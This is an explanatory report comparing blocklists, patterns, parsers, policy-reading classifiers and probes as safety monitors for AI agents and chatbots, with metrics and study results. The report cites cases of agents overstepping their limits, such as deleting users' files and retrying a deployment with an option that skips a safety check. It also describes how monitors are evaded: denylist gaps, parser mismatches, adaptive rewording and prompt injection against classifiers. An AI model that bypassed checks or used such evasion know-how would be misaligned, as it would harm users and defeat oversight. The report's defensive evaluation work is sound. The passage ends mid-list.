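# Detecting whole classes of dangerous behaviour: blocklists, patterns, trained classifiers and probes compared

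## What it means to describe a class of dangers instead of listing its members

A safety monitor for an AI system is a program that inspects what people send to a model, what the model writes, or what it is about to do, and flags anything that looks dangerous. Its builders have to specify what counts as dangerous. They can do this one hazard class at a time, where a hazard class is a set of inputs, outputs or actions that should raise a flag because they lead to the same kind of harm. They can specify a class by enumeration, which means listing its known members, or by structural description, which means giving a property that the members share. A structural description also covers members that nobody has thought to list.

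Accidental file deletion shows the difference. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, write scripts and change files on a user's computer, occasionally destroy files the user wanted to keep. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes how a developer asked an agent to tidy a desktop. The agent's script ran `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation, on a folder the agent had wrongly identified as empty. This deleted fifteen years of family photographs, which the developer later recovered from a backup.

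Another developer lost his home directory, about 700 GB, while an agent was testing a check against dangerous deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The check correctly marked the home directory as a dangerous target, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory.

A third case rests on one developer's account in a Reddit post that no longer exists. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that he asked the agent for a fresh copy of a testing environment, and it wrote its own cleanup script. The old environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the script followed these pointers into the live project. It deleted about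 55,550 files, some 7,300 as intended and 48,218 by mistake.

After a first accident, people naturally add the deletion command `rm -rf` to a blocklist. This takes little effort and would stop an exact repeat, but it might not stop a cleanup script that an agent writes for the task. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automated check that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions, Anthropic concedes about one of its own lists of risky permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

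A structural description of the same class might be "any action that irreversibly destroys files the user did not ask to have destroyed". Anthropic takes this approach when it instructs its classifier to judge an action's "real-world impact" over the surface text of the command. The description covers all three accidents, but it is much harder to apply than a list because little of what it refers to appears in the command. Whether a loss is irreversible depends on backups, and whether the user asked for it depends on the conversation. In the Windows case, one run of one script deleted both the right files and the wrong ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) expresses the general point as H = h(T, I, C), where whether a request is harmful (H) depends on its text (T), the intent behind it (I) and the context of use (C), including who has authorised what. A detector with access only to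 T can only infer I and C from the text.

Between a bare list and a full statement of the harm lie several intermediate kinds of description. The detectors in the coming sections would express the file-destroying class as follows:

- A blocklist, or denylist where it covers an agent's commands, holds exact strings such as `rm -rf` and flags any command that contains one.
- A pattern matcher, such as a regular expression, describes a form of text: `rm` followed by options that include both `r` and `f`, in any order, whatever folder comes next.
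- A command parser splits the command into program, options and targets, works out which folders the targets are, and flags a recursive deletion outside the agent's working folder.
- A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives a written rule at the time of use, for instance "block any action that permanently destroys files the user did not ask to remove", and judges each action against it.
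- A trained classifier starts from a collection of agent actions that people have labelled destructive or harmless, and training fits a boundary between the two groups.
- A probe also learns from labelled cases, but its input is the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes text, and its description of the class is usually a direction among those numbers.

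Trained classifiers and probes blur the distinction between listing and describing a little. Their labelled examples are themselves a list, which developers hope training will turn into a broader description. Nobody wrote that description and nobody can simply read it, so experiments are needed to find out how much broader it is.

### From a score to an alarm

Each of these detectors assigns a case x a score s(x) and flags the case when the score exceeds a threshold τ. A blocklist's score can only be 0 or 1, so the threshold needs no tuning. A trained classifier or a probe produces a continuous score, so somebody has to choose τ.

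Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful cases flagged and FN the number missed. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of harmless cases flagged and TN the number passed. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, and a detector that flags everything has a rate of 100% on both, so neither rate means much without the other.

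Researchers often prefer a single number that needs no threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ is the score of the harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve does not identify any one threshold as the right one (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

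A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose a detector scores 100 destructive agent actions and 1,000 harmless ones. Fifty of the harmless actions, perhaps legitimate bulk deletions of temporary files, score above every destructive action, and the other 950 score below every destructive action. A random destructive action then outranks a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95, which most readers would consider good. But any threshold that flags fewer than 50 harmless actions is above every destructive action's score. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1%, or 10 harmless actions, would therefore catch no destructive actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result in practice, with a probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at its chosen threshold.

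A threshold that works in testing may fail in use. A common way to set one is to score a set of harmless calibration prompts and choose the threshold so that only a share α of them, perhaps 1%, scores above it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes this method formally. It keeps the false-positive rate near α for prompts like those in the calibration set. But real users may write quite differently from the people who compile test sets, and the method doesn't guarantee the same rate on their prompts. This kind of gap between the data used to develop a detector and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift.

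A false-alarm rate per action can badly understate how often a user sees false alarms per task, because an agent may take dozens of actions in a single task and each could raise one. Gao calculates that if each harmless action has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, a harmless task of ten actions has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of raising at least one. With 20 actions, the chance is 64%. Independence is a simplification, and the figures would be lower if alarms clustered on the same tasks.

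The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. When Anthropic's system blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. The system notifies a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm mostly just leads to one retry. A monitor that ended the session at every flag would need a far lower false alarm rate.

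### Rare dangers and false alarms

When dangerous cases are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, a hypothetical monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate reads one million exchanges, of which 10 are dangerous. On average, it catches 9.5 of the dangerous exchanges and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so about 0.94% of its roughly 1,010 flags are correct.

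In general, if π is the share of cases that are dangerous (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses this formula to restate test results at a realistic base rate. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters:

| Dangerous cases per million | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
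|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.94% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.01% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.001% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |

Detecting every dangerous case would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Cutting false positives a hundredfold would raise it substantially, as would a hundredfold increase in the number of dangerous cases, so the calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of the base rate. Neither AUROC nor the false-positive rate shows when this share is low. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that the false-positive rate divides false alarms by the number of all harmless cases, so it can look small even when there are many false alarms.

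In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be genuine, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

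Axelsson also pointed out that making a pattern more general, to catch more variations of an attack, increases the risk of false alarms. Widening `rm -rf` to "any command that deletes files" will catch more accidents, but it will also stop an agent every time it clears out its own temporary folder. Describing a class by what its members share is meant to provide this breadth, but when the hazard is rare, the added false alarms can outnumber the real detections.

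### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Claims that a detector "generalises" or is "robust" can refer to quite different tests, and success in one is weak evidence about the others.

A test on novel instances uses members of the hazard class that differ from those used to write or train the detector. If a developer built a detector entirely from accidents with shell commands, the script that followed Windows junctions would be a novel instance, because it causes the same harm through a new mechanism. A fair test needs cases that the builders could not have tuned against. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic also cautions in the announcement that a miss rate on deliberately hostile cases does not give the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

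One-off rewording changes the form of a case once, keeping its meaning, without using the detector's verdicts to choose the change. The command `rm -rf photos` might become `rm -r -f photos`, or a line of Python that removes the same folder. A detector can do well on such rewordings and badly on novel instances. For example, a parser that resolves every shell command correctly would recognise that `rm -r -f photos` does the same thing as the original, but it would not detect a deletion in cloud storage.

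In adaptive rewording, someone sees that the detector has flagged an attempt, revises it, and tries again. A determined jailbreaker does this with prompts written to make a model give help that it was trained or guarded to refuse. A mild form can also occur without any hostile person. Anthropic lists an incident in which an agent's deployment command failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

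Average accuracy on a fixed set of rewordings is weak evidence about this last test. If a detector catches 95% of them, an attacker who can keep trying still needs only one miss. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 51% after 14 tries and 90% after 45. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and can improve their chances, though a provider that suspends accounts after repeated flags limits the number of tries. The average can also hide where the misses are. A detector that always catches 19 equally common styles of rewording and never catches the twentieth also scores 95%, but anyone who discovers the twentieth style gets through every time.

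For this reason, a guarantee against every possible attacker has to start from the worst case. In its formal analysis of attacks that unfold over a sequence of messages, *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) characterises a monitor by its worst-case error rates, so its bounds hold whatever strategy the attacker follows. Experiments can rarely measure such rates directly, but researchers can at least say which test they ran. Schwarz, for example, states that a fixed set of text transformations does not establish robustness to adaptive attackers.

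### Four positions

People who build monitors disagree about which kind of description to trust most. Supporters of explicit rules argue that anyone can inspect them and that they give the same answer every time. Supporters of written policies want a detector that can take meaning and context into account, and whose definition of harm they can change by editing a paragraph. Those who favour trained classifiers doubt that anyone can fully write down the boundary between harmful and harmless, and prefer to learn it from examples. Supporters of probes argue that the monitored model has already largely interpreted its input, so a small classifier that needs little compute can use the result. The four groups disagree about whether detectors catch dangers that their builders never anticipated, whether they still work when someone rewords a request, and whether they respond to harm or only to what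 sounds harmful. They also disagree about whether different detectors miss different things, so that combining them helps.

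## The case for explicit rules: blocklists, patterns and parsers

An explicit rule is a condition that a person writes and a program checks. Virus scanners, spam filters and firewalls have used such rules for decades, and a list of forbidden commands is still a common safeguard for AI agents. The same input always gets the same answer, usually within a millisecond, and the program records which rule caused each flag. Rules also need no labelled examples of the harm, so they work as soon as someone writes them. A rule can describe anything from a single string to the effect of a whole command, and how much of a hazard class it covers depends on what it describes.

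### From exact strings to counted terms

Exact matching against a blocklist almost never causes false alarms if the entries are long and specific, such as the fingerprints of known malicious files. But changing one character avoids the match.

A single regular expression, `rm\s+-[a-z]*(r[a-z]*f|f[a-z]*r)`, matches `rm -rf`, `rm -fr` and `rm -rvf`, all of which run `rm` with both the `r` and `f` options. It also flags a harmless command that prints the warning "never use rm -rf", because it matches the text whether or not the shell would run it as a command. Developers can patch such errors one at a time, but no patch lets a regular expression in the strict sense track nesting to arbitrary depth. A shell command can contain another command inside brackets or quotation marks, and that command can contain a third.

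In long documents a single match means little, since one technical term can turn up in a news story or a medical leaflet. Counting helps. For a blocklist B and a document d, the rule computes

n(d) = Σ 1[t occurs in d], summed over the terms t in B

and flags the document when n(d) reaches some number k.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of count with k = 2 to filter language models' training data. The team wanted models that had never learned the background biology relevant to biological weapons, and used a public set of labelled papers as a stand-in for that knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and checked that each was relevant on its own. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in papers on the hazardous topics. The final list had 6,178 terms.

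Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. That cleared 91.58% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main stage of training, and 90.64% of the 89 million in a shorter final stage. The rest could go to a second detector, a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. This arrangement, in which a detector that needs little computation screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more, is called a cascade. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the first detector uses string lookups on ordinary processors, and the whole pipeline adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

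The team trained one model on data filtered by the blocklist alone. For another, they used the blocklist alone in the main stage and the full cascade in the final stage, which cut the share of final-stage documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. They tested both on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous biology, leaving out questions that models could answer from the options alone. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2%, the blocklist-only model 34.7% and the partial-cascade model 33.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier therefore kept much harmless text in the training data without a visible loss of safety.

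In the team's own tests, the blocklist detected about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, and between 44% and 58% of its flags were correct. The 98% is probably too high, because O'Brien and colleagues drew part of the test data from ordinary web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The test could hardly reveal web pages that discuss the subject in terms that aren't on the blocklist.

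The low share of correct flags matters less here than it would in a live monitor, since a false alarm only removes one document out of hundreds of millions. A crude rule suits a job like this, where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. EleutherAI reports being surprised that removing about 10% of the training data did so little harm to scores on most general benchmarks.

Rules can still require examples. The blocklist needed no training, but writing it took thousands of labelled papers.

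### Rules about what a command does

A parser can work out the structure of a command exactly, which it can't do for ordinary prose. A rule that checks the parsed program, options and targets gives the same verdict however someone orders or spaces the options. It also ignores a command that only prints a warning containing `rm -rf`, because there `rm -rf` is just an argument to the program that prints it.

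Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a guard of this kind and compared it with simpler and costlier alternatives. The guard first normalises a command, for instance by undoing simple encodings, and parses it. It then scores four aspects between 0 and 1: what the command does, which files it touches, whether it matches one of 139 known risky patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. The total is a weighted sum:

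score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The guard allows commands that score below 0.15, issues a warning for scores from 0.15 up to 0.35, and denies commands that score 0.35 or higher. A command that scores 0.6 for meaning and 0 on everything else gets 0.18 overall, which leads to a warning. The path score is lower for reading than for writing, so displaying a system file is low-risk and overwriting it is high-risk. The rules-only version also blocks commands that get a warning, while the full version uses a language model to review the warnings that the rules leave in doubt.

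The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands:

| Guard | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE, with a language model for doubtful cases | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |

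On this test, the rules beat the language model on both error rates and took less than a hundredth of the time. Liu and colleagues also switched off parts of the guard one at a time. Detection fell to 42.27% without the scores for meaning, to 52.73% without the path scores, and only to 73.18% without the syntax tree analysis. Most of the gain over regular expressions seems to come from the developers' written knowledge of what programs do and which disk locations matter, rather than from parsing.

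The guard's decisions are also easy to check. Each one has a trace of the normalised command, the four scores and the verdict. Of the 139 patterns, 123 cite an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, and the other 16 have a written reason. An operator who disagrees with a block can find the line that caused it and change it.

These results depend on the test data. The developers tuned the guard on commands from the same collections as the main test, although they kept close variants of a command from appearing in both the tuning and test data. On three outside collections of dangerous commands, paired with different harmless ones, the rules-only version had false-positive rates between 8.94% and 15.94%. On one of these collections, of published exploit code, the 22 regular expressions did better overall than the elaborate guard because the code relied on a few stereotyped destructive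 commands.

The guard's performance is also sensitive to its thresholds. Lowering the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised detection on the main test to 96.82%, but it also raised the false-positive rate to 23.10%. Even at the chosen setting, if 1% of commands were dangerous, the rules-only guard would block about 76 dangerous commands and 180 harmless ones in every 10,000, so only about 30% of its blocks would be correct.

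The guard also checks only one command at a time. The command that starts a cleanup script like the one in the Windows accident may contain nothing suspicious, because the deletions are in the script file, which this kind of guard does not analyse.

### The same progression in virus detection

Virus scanners went through these steps much earlier. The classic scanner compares files with a database of signatures, which are byte sequences typical of known viruses. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, by Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, explains that this approach is vulnerable because a signature captures the form of the machine code, which virus writers can change. They can rename registers, reorder instructions or insert instructions that do nothing. The 2008 journal version notes that such changes have to preserve what the program does, or the virus would stop working.

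This suggests writing the rule about the part that has to stay the same. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) does this with behaviour templates. A template is a short abstract program with placeholders where a signature would have specific registers and addresses. For example, a template might describe a loop that reads a block of memory, transforms it, writes the result elsewhere and then jumps to it, which is how a virus with an encrypted body unpacks itself. The detector looks for a stretch of the suspect program that has the same effect on memory as the template when the placeholders are filled with some choice of real registers and addresses. Junk instructions don't prevent a match if they leave that effect unchanged.

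*Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* reports that, in its experiments, templates detected variants of known malware with relatively low run-time overhead and withstood common obfuscations. Dalla Preda and colleagues later proved the stronger property that the detector is complete with respect to several of these obfuscations, meaning that it catches every variant they can produce from a virus it covers. Such a proof is possible only because the rule and the obfuscation both have exact definitions. The proof does not cover viruses that do their damage by some other behaviour, and somebody still has to write templates for those.

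One might hope to go further and write a single rule for the harmful behaviour itself. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can do this perfectly for viruses. Suppose that a procedure D takes any program and always answers correctly whether that program infects others. Then someone can write a program V that does the following:

1. V runs D on V's own code.
2. If D's answer is "virus", V stops without infecting anything.
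3. If D's answer is "not a virus", V infects another program.

Any answer D gives about V is wrong, so D cannot exist. The argument has the same form as Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It also applies to other things a program might or might not do, such as deleting a user's files.

Any rule that classifies every possible program by its behaviour must therefore misclassify some of them. The designer can limit the mistakes to false alarms by flagging every program the detector cannot prove harmless, or to misses by flagging only those it can prove harmful. The designer can also shrink the problem by refusing to analyse anything outside a simple language in which the question has a computable answer.

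Cohen's proof applies to any detector that is a program, including a trained classifier or a language model that applies a policy, so it is a mistake to treat it as an argument against rules in particular, as is sometimes done. The proof also gives no error rate. A detector could be wrong about some contrived programs and still be right about nearly everything people actually run.

### How complete are real denylists?

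Most developers who restrict a coding agent write a denylist in a settings file, which is simpler than a behaviour template. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules in total. The lists were for three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode.

The study covers seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Its authors could not ask every developer what a list was for, so they inferred it. If a list blocks at least one command that performs an operation, they assume that its author wanted to block the operation. The list is incomplete for that operation if some other command on the same machine performs it and no rule matches. For each operation they computed

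share incomplete = (lists that block some but not all commands for it) / (lists that block at least one)

To find the missing commands, the researchers had a language model read the documentation of each program on a standard Linux system and propose ways the program might perform one of the seven operations. They ran every proposal in an isolated environment with marker files and counted it only if the effect occurred. If a proposal failed, they returned it to the model with the error message, for up to five rounds of repair.

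Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete, depending on which of the seven operations they were meant to block. Chen and Lin give no overall figure. The true shares can only be higher, because the language model will have missed some commands. Incomplete lists were a little less common in popular projects for some operations, but their share stayed above 44.4% in every group of projects. Only 11 of the lists came from projects with 1,000 or more stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

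The study also tested explanations for the gaps. Less widely used programs were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that the lists' authors did not think of them. Programs that can perform several of the operations evaded a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for those that perform only one, perhaps because developers leave versatile tools off a denylist so that the agent can use them for harmless work. The results did not support a third explanation, that the missing programs have hidden abilities. Most of them performed the operation in a way that even a beginner's summary of the program describes.

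The work needed to complete a list by hand varies widely by operation. An author would have to add an average of 217 commands to cover file reading, 54 for deletion, 11 for changes of ownership and 3 for changes of permissions. Listing every command is reasonable for the last two, though newly installed software could add commands that the list misses.

The headline range needs some care because it depends on a generous inference about what developers intended. A developer who forbids one form of recursive deletion may only have wanted to prevent that accident, and may have been happy to let the agent delete single files. In the usual design, a command that no list covers goes to the user for approval, so a gap in a denylist doesn't mean that the command runs. That safeguard is weaker than it sounds, though, since users accept 93% of such requests, according to figures from Anthropic that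 Chen and Lin cite.

The study also assumes an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes. An agent that errs by accident will mostly use common commands, which people tend to remember when they write a blocklist. Deletion is an exception, because a deletion program's popularity made almost no difference to whether the lists covered it.

### Describing what is permitted

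A denylist lets through everything its author forgot to list, and a miss may go unnoticed until the damage is done. An allowlist describes the permitted commands and holds everything else for approval, so an omission causes a false alarm, which someone will notice and can correct. An allowlist is also less work to write, because an agent needs only a few dozen kinds of command for most work, while there is no such limit on the ways to do harm.

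Naming the permitted programs is not enough, however. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, examined the checks that eight widely used coding agents apply before they run a command. Each checker let through between 9 and 47 of 55 test cases in which a command used only permitted, supposedly read-only programs but still changed files or started other programs. This happened because the rules covered the program's name but not what its options could do.

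Li found a second type of failure. A checker parses a command, approves it, and passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. If the two parsers disagree, the shell runs something other than what the checker approved. In one agent, matching an allow rule also switched off the sandbox, the operating-system layer that would have prevented the damage.

Li's remedy, a gate called ShellPlan, parses a command only once. It accepts a strict subset of the shell language and translates the command into a plan that lists each program with its arguments and files. It then checks every part of the plan against a description of permitted uses, which specifies the options, number of file names and accompanying settings allowed for each program. If everything fits, ShellPlan executes the plan directly, without passing the text to a shell. Otherwise, it escalates the command to a person for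 a decision.

ShellPlan gets around Cohen's result by shrinking the language it has to analyse. It escalates general-purpose language interpreters as a class, rather than trying to work out what an arbitrary program would do. The commands that remain are simple enough for it to determine their effects. Li proves that the gate runs only what it has approved. Li also proves a limit on which files an approved plan can change, assuming the permitted programs behave as specified.

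To test the gate, Li assembled six sets of attacks and kept the 4,174 cases that had a forbidden effect when run in isolation. ShellPlan admitted none of them under read-only policies. The eight vendors' checkers admitted between 0.9% and 45.9% of the 968 cases in one of the six sets. In a separate experiment with working agents, ShellPlan's checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task.

To measure the cost to harmless work, Li used 161 commands that only read files and 316 that do more than that, and gave ShellPlan and seven of the vendors' checkers equivalent read-only policies:

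| Checker | Harmless commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| ShellPlan | 7.45% | 0 |
| Roo Code | 2.48% | 12 |
| Qwen Code | 1.86% | 53 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.73% | 39 |
| OpenCode | 2.48% | 48 |
| Continue | 11.18% | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.39% | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 22.98% | 2 |

ShellPlan escalated 12 harmless commands. Four checkers escalated fewer and three escalated more, but all seven let forbidden commands through. The eighth vendor's checker, from Cline, had no equivalent policy. It escalated none of the harmless commands and allowed 219 of the others.

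Li also ran ten language models as agents, with nobody available to approve escalated commands. Attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate, in 6 of 90 when a separate language model screened the commands, and in none under ShellPlan. The screening took about six seconds per task. But the agents completed only 74 of 100 harmless tasks under ShellPlan, compared with 87 under language-model screening and 93 without a gate.

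The four smaller models accounted for most of the loss, completing 18 of 40 tasks instead of 33. The six most capable models completed 56 of 60, often by rewriting a rejected command in a form that the gate accepts. A fixed rule makes such recovery easier because it can return a specific reason for the refusal and will always accept the corrected version.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The work is a preprint by a single author, who designed both the gate and most of the attacks. Before the tested version, two rounds of auditing had found 14 security flaws in earlier versions. This partly supports explicit rules, because a reviewer could find the faults by reading the code line by line, but it also shows that a careful author can get such rules wrong. The 4,174 attacks are also not a random sample, so a score of zero does not give the probability that the next attack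 will succeed.

The more serious limit is coverage. On recorded sessions from one outside source, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, about 75%. On sessions from another, it admitted none of 108, because the agent in those sessions began every command by changing the working folder, which the gate did not support. Two missing features accounted for almost 90% of the unnecessary escalations across both sources, so adding them could probably fix much of the problem.

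The approach seems harder to extend to work that changes files. When Li gave ShellPlan permission to write in the project folder, it still allowed only 2 of 20 ordinary changes there under one policy and 4 of 20 under another. A read-only policy would have prevented all three file-deletion accidents, but it would also have prevented the agent from tidying the desktop, which was the task. Once an agent may delete some files, whether to allow a particular deletion depends on what the user asked for, which the command does not show.

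Parsers are even less suited to requests in plain language. A program can compute the effect of a shell command from its parts, but a question to a chatbot has no defined effect to compute. The rules available for such questions are essentially those that O'Brien and colleagues applied to documents, which match and count words.

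## The case for a written policy that a language model applies

A language model can usually work out what a request means even when a parser can't. A policy-reading classifier uses this ability to apply a written policy, like the rules a company writes for its human moderators, and can reason about each case before giving a verdict.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a pair of models that OpenAI released for this purpose, recommends four parts for a policy. For the file-destroying class, they might read:

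- Instructions: Judge the agent's next action. Answer 1 if it violates this policy and 0 if it does not, and name the rule that applies.
- Definitions: To "destroy" a file is to delete or overwrite it so that the user cannot restore it from a backup or an earlier version.
- Criteria: It is a violation to destroy files that the user did not ask to remove, or to delete a folder without first checking its contents. It is not a violation to delete temporary files that the agent created itself.
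- Examples: The user asks for a tidier desktop, and the agent deletes a folder that it assumes is empty (1). The agent clears its own temporary folder after a test (0).

The examples should be close to the boundary, where a definition alone leaves the most doubt. OpenAI also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the models can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens.

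### What prose can do that rules and labels cannot

The main argument for a written policy is that it can state the harm itself. One of OpenAI's sample policies, on dangerous activities for teenagers, permits the question "Why is the Benadryl Challenge dangerous?" but forbids a message urging someone to try the challenge, which is a dare to take too much of a medicine. Both texts name the challenge, so a blocklist would treat them alike.

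A written policy is also quick to change. A team that uses a trained classifier has to collect thousands of labelled examples, and has to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy and learns it only indirectly, from what the flagged examples have in common. When a language model applies the policy, an editor can change a paragraph and rerun old cases the same day to see which verdicts change. OpenAI, which has an internal tool of this kind called Safety Reasoner, often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the real risks. The approach suits new harms, for which few examples exist.

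The model can also give its reasons and cite the rule it applied. A reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can then see whether the problem lies in the policy's wording or in how the model interpreted it. However, the reasons do not prove how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the two models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they received.

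### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models to label text under whatever policy a developer supplies. It built them by further training two of its open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer puts the policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message, and chooses a low, medium or high level of reasoning. The developer also decides what happens to flagged text.

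OpenAI's internal test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right label under every one of them. OpenAI also used two public collections of labelled text: a moderation set that it released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to an open-source chatbot. It scored these with F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms:

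F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct, so it is low if either is low. For example, a detector that catches 80% of harmful cases and whose flags are correct 60% of the time has an F1 of 69%.

| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
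| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The two models matched or beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, on the internal test and the 2022 set, and did slightly worse on ToxicChat. The extra training added 11 to 14 percentage points on the internal test but only about 3 to 4 points of F1 on the public sets. General models' answers may already match most of the public labels, which leaves less for the training to improve.

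The scoring behind the 46% accuracy is harsh because a case counts as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right in only 0.86⁵, or about 47%, of cases. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy per policy. It reports in the user guide that adding policies to a prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

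The F1 scores also depend on how common harm is in the test set. The hypothetical monitor from the base-rate example, with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would have an F1 of 97% if half the cases were harmful, but about 2% if 10 in a million were.

OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. The reasoning also takes a lot of computation, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. To reduce this, the company uses smaller classifiers to decide which content needs the full review.

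A detector that follows written instructions can also follow instructions contained in the text it judges. OpenAI tested whether a user message could make the models write "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The larger model passed 72.8% of these tests and the smaller one 51.2%, both lower than the models they were built from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the results don't measure the failure rate in classification, but a classifier also receives the developer's policy in the system message and the text under review in the user message.

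### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask its user to approve most commands. In auto mode, a classifier that reads a policy handles most of these approvals instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan.

Tools that only read or search run without going through the classifier, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described the system.

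The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the tool output because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when both were included. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

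The policy has a fixed part, which explains how to work out what an action does and whether the user authorised it, and three parts that users can edit. One describes which code repositories, services and storage the user trusts. Another has more than 20 rules about what to block, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
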